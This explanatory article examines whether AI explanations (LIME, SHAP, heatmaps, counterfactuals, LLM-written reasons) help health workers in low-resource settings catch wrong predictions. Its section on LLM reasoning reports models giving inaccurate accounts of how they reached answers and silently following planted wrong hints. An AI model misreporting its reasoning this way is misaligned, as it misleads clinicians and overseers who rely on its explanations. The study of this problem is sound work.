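# Explainable AI for health workers in low-resource settings, and whether it helps them rebut wrong predictions

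## Who uses medical AI where doctors are scarce, and why explain it to them?

Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. In medicine, the output may be a diagnosis, a risk score or a paragraph of advice, and someone has to decide whether to act on it. Most research on these methods is aimed at Western users or specialists. In low-resource settings, which are short of doctors, laboratories and money, the decision often falls to a community health worker (CHW) or a clinical officer. A CHW is a local person with a few weeks to a few years of health training who gives basic care, often in patients' homes. A clinical officer is a mid-level clinician who does much of the work a doctor would do elsewhere. Both now receive AI tools but have few ways to check the output. Many researchers hope that explanations will let them notice when the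 AI is wrong.

### The workers

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the mostly rich countries of the OECD average 3.9, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a report by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues on a trial in Kenya. Countries fill the gap in different ways, and the evidence on AI explanations comes from at least three different kinds of worker.

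An Indian ASHA (Accredited Social Health Activist) looks after the village she lives in. India has over a million ASHAs (Onmanorama, 2025). The details vary by state. In the north-eastern state of Assam, NHM Assam's *Community Processes Guidelines 2024-26* require eight years of schooling, but relax this if no suitable candidate comes forward. A new ASHA gets 8 days of induction, then 20 more of training, and covers about 1,000 people. Her duties include listing pregnant women, following up vaccinations and referring anyone who has coughed for more than two weeks. Every month she also helps measure the upper arms of local children aged six months to five years, and refers any child whose arm measures under 11.5 centimetres. Much of her clinical work consists of applying a fixed rule and then making a referral. One supervisor mentors 10 to 20 ASHAs. Officially she is a volunteer who earns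 incentives for tasks, as India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told parliament in *Social Security for ASHA Workers in Kerala* (2025).

A Nigerian community health extension worker (CHEW) has a three-year diploma, or a two-year certificate at the junior grade, and works mainly in a primary care clinic. National Standing Orders, a government manual, describe the common diseases and limit what each grade may do. *We just have to help* (Ajisegiri, Abimbola and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 77 health workers, most of them CHEWs, in 13 clinics in 2019. Only 36% worked in a clinic with a doctor, and 16% received no supervision. The researchers picked the clinics for variety, so these figures may not hold for Nigeria as a whole. Although 88% of the workers routinely monitored the blood pressure of patients with hypertension, only 66% had formal training in it. One focus group counted any blood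 sugar above 5.9 millimoles per litre as diabetes, though the usual threshold for a fasting sample is 7.0. A CHEW who believes this would not notice the same mistake in an AI tool, and would object to a tool that used the correct threshold.

Kenyan clinical officers diagnose and prescribe after three years of training and a one-year internship. Kenya had 25,000 clinical officers and 13,000 doctors in 2020, and only about 200 family physicians for some 54 million people, according to *Family Health Clinical Officers* (Linley, 2024). Linley also cites a systematic review that found no difference in quality of care between mid-level and higher-level health workers, which is a reason not to treat clinical officers as a stopgap. They often lack a senior colleague to ask, and they also lack time. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in the clinics that Agweyu and colleagues studied, and any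 AI explanation has to fit within that time.

Because of these differences, results from an experiment with one group of health workers may apply poorly to another. A clinical officer usually has their own diagnosis to compare with the AI's, but an ASHA often has none because her job is to spot a sign and refer the patient.

All three are short of tests. Yadav, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Availability of essential diagnostics in ten low-income and middle-income countries*, analysed surveys of more than 8,000 health facilities. The typical essential test was available in 19.1% of primary care facilities without a doctor or nurse, and in 49.2% of those with one. Malaria tests were common, but almost no primary care facility had ultrasound. The surveys date from 2004 to 2018, and availability was rising in the four countries with repeat surveys, so it is probably somewhat better today.

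The main argument for explaining AI to these workers in particular is that they have few tests to check it against. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a clinician in a rich hospital who doubts an AI result can order another test or ask a subspecialist, but a clinician in a poor district often can't, so the output itself has to be interpretable. The premise is sound, but the conclusion needs more support than the paper gives it. A blood test provides evidence from outside the AI system, while an explanation comes from the system whose output is in doubt. The explanation can replace the test only if the worker knows enough to recognize bad reasons.

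### The tools

Medical AI for these workers comes in two kinds. The first, a predictor, takes a fixed kind of input, such as a photograph or a checklist of symptoms, and returns a label or a score. BiliCam, for instance, is an app that uses a photograph to detect newborn jaundice, a yellowing of the skin caused by a build-up of bilirubin in the blood. Other predictors read rapid diagnostic tests. Researchers have also evaluated AI screening for tuberculosis in Malawi and for diabetic eye disease in Bangladesh.

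The second family is large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text and can give both advice and written reasons for it. Agweyu and colleagues tested one such tool, AI Consult, in 16 clinics of the private Kenyan chain Penda Health. The tool is built into the electronic patient record. As the clinical officer enters symptoms, a diagnosis and a treatment plan, it sends the notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which automatically returns comments on the diagnosis and treatment. If the model classes something in the notes as incorrect or harmful, the officer sees a red alert, which they can ignore.

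Other LLM tools answer questions or review a case. In Nigeria, according to Grand Challenges' *A Large Language Model (LLM) Tool to Support Frontline Health Workers*, Nirmal Ravi of EHA Clinics is developing "second opinions" for community health extension workers (CHEWs), modelled on what a supervising physician might advise after hearing the CHEW's report. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics, starting in Rwanda, as The Borgen Project reported.

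A predictor outputs a label without reasons, so developers have to add a separate method to generate them. An LLM can produce both advice and fluent reasons for it, in text that looks much like a note from a colleague, but those reasons may not match what the model actually computed.

### Catching errors in a system that is usually right

The clearest evidence of how good the AI can be compared with the people it advises comes from Rwanda. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 CHWs in four districts to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Nurses screened the 7,143 recordings for quality and kept 5,609. Local general practitioners and senior nurses then wrote answers to nearly all of them, and five LLMs answered the same questions. Senior Rwandan doctors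 scored the answers to a random sample of questions, 506 in the final count. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omissions, likelihood of harm and fit with local conditions.

Google's Gemini-2 had the highest average score, 4.49. It scored 4.56 on questions in English and beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. All five models outscored the clinicians. The models scored about 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda but stayed ahead, except for Meditron-70B, which produced unusable text in that language. An LLM answer cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's.

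Some of that lead may be due to length. In the example that Rutunda and colleagues print, a CHW asks how to help a 52-year-old woman who has become distressed during commemorations of the 1994 genocide. The clinician replies in two sentences that she may have post-traumatic stress disorder and needs a psychiatrist. Gemini-2's answer fills a page with breathing exercises, a warning not to question her about the events, places to refer her, and a suggestion to check whether she has enough to eat. The long answer is probably better for someone sitting beside the patient. But Rutunda and colleagues suspect that their raters favoured structured, comprehensive replies, and the clinicians were marked down considerably for omissions. The test was also simpler than practice, because each question got a single reply with no follow-up, and the nurses had already removed questions that lacked essential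 details.

The comparison did not include answers from CHWs. But CHWs have much less training than the general practitioners, so they probably would not have outscored them, and the AI would likely answer many questions better than the CHW who consults it. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the gap has probably grown.

Better-informed advice can still be unreliable. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of AI Consult's advice that had come with a red alert. The panel rated about 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4% as neutral, and the remaining 42 pieces as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

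A little arithmetic shows what this asks of the user. Suppose that 4 of every 100 pieces of advice are bad. A clinical officer who follows all of them makes 4 mistakes. A more sceptical officer rejects 10, and does rather well at it, catching 2 of the 4 bad ones. That officer has also thrown out 8 good ones, and ends up with 10 mistakes. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, overruling the AI pays only when the user is right more than half the time they do it, against a system that is right 96% of the time. General suspicion won't achieve this. The worker needs some way to tell *which* advice is bad, and that is what an explanation would have to supply. (The costs are often unequal, of course. An unnecessary referral does less damage than a missed case of severe jaundice, and a worker may sensibly overrule the AI on weaker grounds when the safer course is cheap.)

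### What an explanation is supposed to do

An explanation here means anything that accompanies an AI output to show the user why the system produced it. For example, a jaundice app might outline a baby's palms and soles as the areas that most influenced its "severe" result.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, as when an app reports "no jaundice" for a baby who has it and the ASHA reassures the parents and leaves. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, as when a clinical officer dismisses a correct alert about a dangerous dose. Automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. For example, a CHEW with a positive malaria test in hand might treat the patient for a different illness because the software ranked that illness first.

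Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement, is only one cause of over-reliance. An ASHA may also accept a wrong result because she has no view of her own to compare it with. Telling her to trust her own judgement would not help her much.

Explanations are meant to give health workers grounds for challenging an AI's output. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 community health workers in rural India about a mock-up of a jaundice app. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, they conclude that current explanation methods do not give users "any level of agency to rebut incorrect predictions". To rebut a prediction here means to judge it wrong, for a reason, and to act on that judgement. They note that researchers and legal frameworks such as the European Union's data protection law treat this as a right of people who use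 AI, and they call for new methods that give workers a reason to question what they see.

People who recommend explanations often have other aims as well, and don't distinguish between them. They want workers to understand what the system did and which inputs mattered, to trust the tool enough to rely on it, and to make better decisions by accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Susanto and colleagues, for example, call explanations critical for safe clinical decisions, but the studies they cite are evidence about trust. Those studies found that clinicians accepted AI results more readily, and viewed them more favourably, when they could understand the results. More trust improves the decisions of a worker who has been rejecting good advice and worsens those of a worker who already accepts everything.

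Most of the CHWs whom Okolo and colleagues interviewed could not make sense of the app's explanations, but the explanations still strengthened their trust in it. Even when health workers understand an explanation, it may not change their decisions. An ASHA might understand that the app gave most weight to the baby's feet and still be unable to say whether the result is right, unless someone has taught her that yellow soles are a sign of severe jaundice.

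## How do the common explanation methods work?

Along with a prediction, a health worker may see a list of symptoms with a bar beside each one, a photograph with a red patch on it, or a paragraph of reasons. A different computation produces each of these, and what she can learn depends on that computation. An explanation can cover how a system works in general or, as Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues put it in *Explainable AI* (2024), "the reason for this particular output". The common methods mostly explain the particular output.

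An invented model will help to show what they do. It estimates the risk that a child has pneumonia from two signs:

| Fast breathing | Fever | Model's risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 |

The tool advises referral at 0.50 or above. A CHW enters both signs, gets 0.70 and wants to know why. With two inputs, the table is a complete explanation. With 50 yes-or-no inputs, it would have about a million billion rows, so any explanation a person can read has to leave out most of the model.

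### LIME

LIME scores how much each input contributed to one prediction, which makes it a feature attribution method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, with a random selection of inputs switched off in each. It runs the model on every copy and records the output. Copies that resemble the real patient get more weight. The software then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the outputs it has collected:

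$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $x$ is the patient and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ for patients close to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by limiting the number of inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues use a squared error weighted by closeness:

$$L=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

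Each $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ lists which of its inputs are switched on, $D$ is its distance from the real patient, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The user sees only the weights of the simple model. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees sneezing and headache in green as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue in red as evidence against it. For a photograph, the software greys out patches and highlights the ones that mattered. This fails when the model responds to something that isn't in any one patch, as in their example of a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as retro. A jaundice app that responded to a photograph's overall tint would pose the same problem.

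The choice of $\sigma$ affects the explanation more than a user would guess. For the child with both signs, if $\sigma$ is so large that all four rows of the table count equally, the best-fitting sum gives fast breathing 0.40 and fever 0.20. If $\sigma$ is so small that the row with neither sign hardly counts, it gives 0.50 and 0.30. Both pairs of numbers describe the model correctly, over different neighbourhoods, but the CHW sees only one pair and doesn't know that there was a choice.

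### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's settings are rules of thumb. Their method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine revealing the inputs to the model one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives, and the software averages that credit over every possible order:

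$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big]$$

$F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs already revealed, and $f(S)$ is the model's output given only those inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

For the child with both signs, the sum goes like this:

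- If fast breathing comes first, the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.40, a gain of 0.30. If it comes after fever, the risk rises from 0.20 to 0.70, a gain of 0.50. The average is 0.40.
- If fever comes first, the gain is 0.10. If it comes after fast breathing, the gain is 0.30. The average is 0.20.

The scores add up to 0.60, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.70. The user typically sees them as bars. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of sharing the credit has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing input scores zero, and an input never loses credit when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

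These numbers don't mean that fast breathing causes pneumonia (pneumonia causes fast breathing) or that it is twice as serious as fever. A severely ill child and a mildly ill one get identical bars if the same two boxes are ticked for both. The table shows that the risk would be 0.30 lower without fever, even though fever's number is 0.20. This is because the two signs together add 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits that extra between them.

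The scores also depend on how the method treats signs that have not yet been revealed. The calculation above treats them as absent, whereas SHAP normally starts from the model's average output over a reference group of patients. If half the children in that group have each sign, independently of the other, the starting point is 0.35, and the scores for the same child and model become 0.225 for fast breathing and 0.125 for fever.

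Real models have too many inputs for software to compute the exact sum. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the computation is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method for the general case. The software therefore samples, and often assumes that inputs are independent, which they seldom are. When it fills in a newborn's unrevealed weight from some other patient, it can create a newborn who weighs 15 kilograms, and the model's output for this impossible case goes into the score.

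### Heatmaps

LIME and SHAP can both produce heatmaps of photographs, but Grad-CAM needs less computation. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues described it in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of learned filters. The last of these layers produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each record where in the image some pattern occurs. In a jaundice app, one map might respond to yellow skin and another to the edge of a blanket.

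The developer picks the output to explain, say the score $y^c$ for "severe jaundice". The software works out how much that score would change if the value in each cell of a map rose slightly. The average over the map's $Z$ cells is the map's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds the maps together in proportion to their weights and sets negative values to zero, which keeps only the regions that pushed the score up:

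$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The user sees this grid stretched over the photograph in colour. The grid is 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, so it shows no fine detail. The method works on an existing network without retraining. It needs only one run forward through the network and part of a run back.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's prediction, but not how the network used them. A red patch on a baby's soles could mean that the network responded to yellow skin or to shadows. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows an extreme case in which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to separate classes better, and it does so on a photograph of a cat and a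 dog, but its heatmaps can still be too coarse to be useful. When Young, Booth and colleagues tried it on skin-cancer models in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), the colour covered almost all of one mole, so a doctor could not tell from it which feature had mattered.

### Similar cases and counterfactuals

A tool can also show past cases that resemble the present one. In its later layers, an image network reduces a photograph to a list of numbers. The software compares this list with the stored lists for its training images and shows the nearest images with their labels. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, selected examples this way using cosine distance, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers. For each new image they showed twelve examples: six that the network had labelled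 correctly, three where it had missed the object and three where it had detected one that wasn't there. Including errors is a good idea because showing only successes would make any network look reliable. However, the network may match photographs of two babies because of the lighting, and the nearest images are not necessarily the ones it learned its rule from.

Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use a loan as their example: the bank turned you down on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted you on £45,000. The software looks for the smallest such change with everything else held constant. For the child with both signs there are two equally small ones. Without fever the risk would have been 0.40, and with normal breathing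 0.20, and in either case the tool would not have advised referral. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, since the smallest change may not be the most useful. (That the advice would differ if the child were two years older is true and no help to anyone.)

A counterfactual explanation tells a CHW which entries the advice depends on, which the SHAP bars do not. But it describes the model, not the illness. Wachter and colleagues stress that their method does not require knowledge of cause and effect. Paracetamol would lower the child's fever, and therefore the model's output, without treating the pneumonia.

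### Reasons written by an LLM

An LLM generates text one fragment at a time, and each new fragment depends on all the text before it. If it writes out its reasoning before the answer (called chain-of-thought), the answer is based partly on that reasoning. If it gives its reasons after the answer, they can't have influenced it. The user may not see either version in full. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that many products hide the original reasoning and show a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing".

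An LLM's explanation of its own advice is the most comfortable kind for a user, because it comes in sentences, can use local words for symptoms, and lets her ask follow-up questions. But unlike the other methods here, no fixed procedure connects the explanation to the model's computation. LIME's weights may approximate the model's behavior poorly, but they are computed from it. When a user asks an LLM why it gave some advice, it generates a likely-sounding continuation of the conversation.

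### When an explanation doesn't match the model

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, regardless of whether the explanation sounds right. A faithful explanation of a bad model should reveal its faults. For example, Young and colleagues found a skin-cancer model that labelled a melanoma harmless with 99.6% confidence, and its heatmap highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. An unfaithful method might have highlighted the mole and hidden the fault.

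Random sampling can make explanations vary between runs. When Young and colleagues ran SHAP twice on the same model and image, the maps had an average similarity of 0.92, where 1 is identical. Grad-CAM, which has no random step, scored exactly 1. The variation between SHAP runs was small compared with the variation between models. Three models with the same overall accuracy gave maps that differed by about 20% on average. This is not necessarily a flaw in the explanations, since equally accurate models can rely on different evidence, but it means an explanation can change after a software update that leaves accuracy unchanged.

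An explanation can also match a model's outputs but be wrong about which inputs the model uses. Rudin describes a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in American data, so a simple imitation of the model could reproduce its predictions fairly well from race, which the model doesn't use.

The best-known test of heatmaps is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. A faithful heatmap should change drastically in both cases. Grad-CAM and simple gradient maps did, but two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same picture however many layers the researchers randomized. These two methods were acting much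 like edge detectors, tracing outlines that would have appeared under any model. A viewer would find such a picture convincing, because a dermatologist would also look at the outline of a mole.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the test's result depends on the task and the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. Failing the test therefore doesn't rule a method out, and passing is only a minimum requirement. People may not learn much about a model even from a heatmap that depends on it. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise an object in a new image. Those who had seen heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who hadn't.

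### How faithful are an LLM's reasons?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions a model's written reasons would have to meet to be faithful. Each step has to matter to the answer, the answer has to depend on the steps, and the text has to include every factor that made an important difference. The paper also asks for the steps to be logically sound, though it allows that a model could reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

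They think LLMs are badly placed to meet these conditions, because a model computes many things in parallel, while a written argument presents one step at a time. They cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation used features that acted like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying.

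Two studies have used medical exam questions to test whether LLMs' answers depend on the evidence they cite. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to quote the part of the question that each reasoning step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and ran the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test with six other LLMs on 150 questions. It removed the clinical concepts that each model had cited, and 23.3% of the removals changed the answer, or 19.2% when the concept was a symptom.

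These figures may be less damning than they look, because medical answers often hold up without any one of the reasons given for them. A doctor who honestly cites five signs of heart failure would usually keep the diagnosis if one of them were hidden. Exam questions also tend to contain several clues to the same answer. This could explain an odd result in the paper by Bolla and colleagues, where cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). They suspect shortcuts, but models may simply get questions right when there are many clues and give less stable answers when there are few.

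In the same study, each model answered every question ten times. It usually gave the same answer but cited largely different concepts. The concepts cited in two runs overlapped by only 3% to 14% on average, depending on the model. Some of these differences must be the same idea in different words, but a worker who asked twice could easily get the same advice with different reasons.

The strongest evidence comes from planting a cause for the model's answer and checking whether it appears in the model's explanation. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The hint almost never appeared in the explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini. It appeared in Claude's in 51% of cases, though Claude followed it about as often as the others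 did. A CHW who types "I think this is malaria, what should I give?" gives the model a milder hint of the same kind, and may get back an argument for malaria that reads like an independent opinion.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have made too much of such tests, because any written account leaves things out and a missing hint may show only that the account is incomplete. They sampled many explanations from small LLMs on general-knowledge questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the formatting. They also found that written reasoning could carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning it. These findings are a fair correction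 to the claim that the reasoning plays no part in the answer, but they don't help a health worker much, because a health worker reads only one explanation.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention the cues that swayed them considerably more often than other LLMs do. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. Even models with this training leave out many cues, yet Barez and colleagues found that of 35 medical AI papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chain-of-thought, 14 relied on it as a true account of the model's workings.

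An unfaithful reason can still be a true statement about medicine. If an LLM advises against a drug because the patient is pregnant, the CHW can look the drug up, however the model reached its answer. She needs to do so because the reasons come from the same stored knowledge as the answer, as *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) observes. Lack and colleagues argue that developers should stop offering such reasons to users, because step-by-step prose looks like deliberation and encourages people to defer to it. They did not test this in an experiment, and withholding the reasons would also deprive the worker of claims she could check.

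### Models simple enough to read

All of these methods explain a model after the fact. Rudin advises using models that don't need such explanations. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, she argues, one could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An imperfect explanation, such as one that agrees with the model 90% of the time, misdescribes the model for some patients, and the user can't tell which.

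A scored checklist is the simplest alternative. For the invented pneumonia model, the checklist could give 2 points for fast breathing and 1 for fever, and advise referral at 3 points. This produces the same advice as the table in all four cases, and a CHW can work it out on paper. If she disagrees with the result, she can point to the line that she thinks is wrong. For example, she might say that the 2 points for fast breathing shouldn't count because the child had just been crying.

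Rudin argues, against the usual objection, that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are named measurements, such as age or temperature. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. A three-rule model using age and past crimes predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs. Long forms are also more likely to contain errors. If 1% of entries are mistyped, more than half of all 130-entry forms contain a mistake. These figures come from electricity and criminal justice, and someone would have to check whether the same holds for sick children in a rural clinic.

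Existing protocols strengthen the case for a checklist. Nigeria's community health extension workers (CHEWs) already work from standing orders, and India's accredited social health activists (ASHAs) follow fixed referral rules. A checklist in the same form uses signs these workers know how to measure. A supervisor can audit it, and a health ministry can approve it line by line.

The best argument for complex models with added explanations starts with inputs such as the pixels of a photograph or the sound of a cough, which aren't named signs that someone could put into a points score. Rudin thinks developers can build some readability into image models, but accepts that readability is harder even to define there. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a method which can explain any model lets developers compare several and pick the best. A protocol is also a compromise that leaves out whatever its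 writers didn't foresee. If a complex model finds children with pneumonia whom the checklist misses, rejecting it because nobody can read it harms those children.

A readable model is the sensible default when a protocol already covers the decision and the worker already records the clinical signs. A developer who wants to replace it should have to show how many more sick children the replacement finds. For photographs, there may be no readable model to choose. Developers can still keep the opaque part small by having a network estimate the bilirubin level from the picture, then using a printed rule to decide whether to refer the patient.

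## What did community health workers make of AI explanations?

The jaundice study by Okolo and colleagues gives the most detailed account of what CHWs make of AI explanations for photographs. The researchers showed simplified LIME and SHAP pictures to 35 CHWs in rural Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. All of the women had trouble understanding the pictures, yet as a group they strongly favoured having explanations in the app.

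### How the study worked

The women were aged 30 to 54 and had been CHWs for 14 years on average. Thirteen had finished only middle school and another 15 had stopped after high school. About three quarters used a smartphone, and none used a computer.

Each participant met the researchers at a community health centre, where she used a tablet to photograph a life-size baby doll that they had coloured yellow. The app displayed a bilirubin level and a severity, but no model analysed the photograph. The researchers had built the screens in a design program, and before each interview they decided which severity the participant would see. They based the explanations on Kramer's rule for judging jaundice by eye. According to the rule, yellowing begins at the head and reaches the palms and soles only when bilirubin is very high. The app therefore highlighted the hands and feet for a "severe" result,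 and the shoulders, arms, torso and legs for a "moderate" one.

Every participant saw two explanations. The LIME screen put the original photograph next to a copy in which yellow marked the regions that had supposedly influenced the app and grey marked the rest, with a colour bar running from low to high importance. The SHAP screen had four pictures of the doll: the original, then one for each severity, in order of the app's supposed confidence. On each severity picture, yellow squares marked the regions that counted most towards that severity and green squares marked those that counted least, with a number line underneath. LIME and SHAP pictures normally use red, but staff at a local partner organisation warned that CHWs associate red with danger, so the researchers replaced it. They asked each woman to think aloud and questioned her about what the pictures meant. At the end they asked which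 explanation she liked better and whether she would find one helpful in a real app.

The researchers studied comprehension and attitudes, so this design can't show whether explanations help anyone reject a wrong prediction. They didn't plant errors for participants to catch or count how many overruled the app. The pictures were also easier to interpret than real heatmaps because they matched a clinical rule, while a real heatmap can highlight a shadow or a blanket. CHWs would probably struggle more with a real model's output.

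### What the workers saw in the pictures

The researchers meant the highlights to show which regions had moved the app towards its answer. The participants' main mistake was to think these regions were diseased. One said that the yellow squares marked infected parts of the body and the green squares healthy parts. This is a natural reading, since the doll was yellow to show jaundice and the highlights were yellow too. Marked body parts in health leaflets also usually have something wrong with them.

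The difference matters most for regions without a highlight. When the researchers asked one participant why the baby's foot wasn't yellow, she answered that the foot had less jaundice than the rest of the body. On the intended reading, the foot was part of the reason for the result. Yellow soles would have pointed to severe jaundice, so the lack of yellow there pointed to moderate jaundice.

When the researchers discussed jaundice without the pictures, every participant knew that it affects the whole body. When looking at a picture, they said that some parts had more jaundice than others. This may partly be loose wording, since Kramer's rule grades severity by where the yellowing appears. But health workers sometimes fail to use what they know. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) had an actor phone 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan, posing as a client, and the ASHAs believed the calls were real. The caller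 asked one ASHA whether getting pregnant again with a nine-month-old at home could be harmful. The ASHA said there was no harm both times she was asked. In an interview afterwards, she correctly described the risks of becoming pregnant too soon after a birth.

In the mock-up, mistaking a region that influenced the prediction for a diseased one did little harm, because the researchers had highlighted places where yellowing matters. With a real model, the same mistake could hide an error. Suppose the model responds to a shadow on the baby's shoulder, and the heatmap highlights the shoulder. A CHW who understands that the highlight shows what the app relied on has a reason to be suspicious, but one who thinks it shows where the disease is will conclude that the shoulder is jaundiced. The second CHW would probably notice a problem only if the highlight fell outside the baby's body, such as on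 the blanket.

The other parts of the screen did not help much. Only one of the 35 women could use the colour bar to interpret the picture. Another saw that about three quarters of the bar was yellow and concluded that the child had jaundice "in three parts" out of four. A third thought the baby could still survive as long as the bar had not turned completely grey. Many participants read −0.000010 on the number line as 10. In a version that gave the app's confidence as percentages, one woman overlooked the percent sign and took "95" for a slightly low body temperature, since Indians usually measure body temperature in Fahrenheit. She gave up this idea when she saw that the other two pictures were labelled 3 and 2.

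Many participants thought the row of pictures on the SHAP screen showed the course of an illness. One described a baby who fell sick, improved with medicine and then relapsed into severe jaundice. Others thought the pictures showed several babies, or that the original photograph showed a healthier child than the annotated copies did. The label "the image you entered" did not clear this up for most of them. Some changed their interpretation each time the researchers asked.

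The participants studied the explanations carefully and looked for meaning in every detail, including details that had none. One noticed that the highlighted patches were darker at the edges than in the middle, and concluded that the jaundice was worst at the edges and trying to spread. Designers therefore have to consider how people will interpret an explanation, as well as what it is meant to convey.

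In one case, close attention to the pictures led some participants to question the app. They had assumed that more yellow squares meant worse jaundice. But when the app predicted moderate jaundice, the picture labelled "moderate" had more yellow squares than the one labelled "severe", because the moderate pattern covers more of the body. Some women pointed this out and suggested that either the labels were wrong or they had misunderstood. No one in the study came closer to rebutting the output, and this objection rested on a misreading. A worker who misunderstands an explanation may reject a correct result as well as accept a wrong one.

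### Why a prediction looked like a measurement

Most participants had never heard of AI. Almost all understood that the app helped diagnose jaundice, but only a few guessed that it worked from skin colour. One thought the app had detected jaundice because the doll looked cranky.

The health workers compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, which give a result without reasons. When a medical test produces a detailed report, a doctor interprets it. The women had therefore never used a device that makes a guess and then explains it. Many treated the app's result as a fixed fact, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation went against their intuition, participants began to doubt their own knowledge of jaundice instead of the app, though Okolo and colleagues don't report how many did.

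A device that measured bilirubin accurately would deserve more trust than a person looking at a baby's skin. But these women deferred to the app without any information about its accuracy, and the researchers had chosen its result before anyone photographed the doll.

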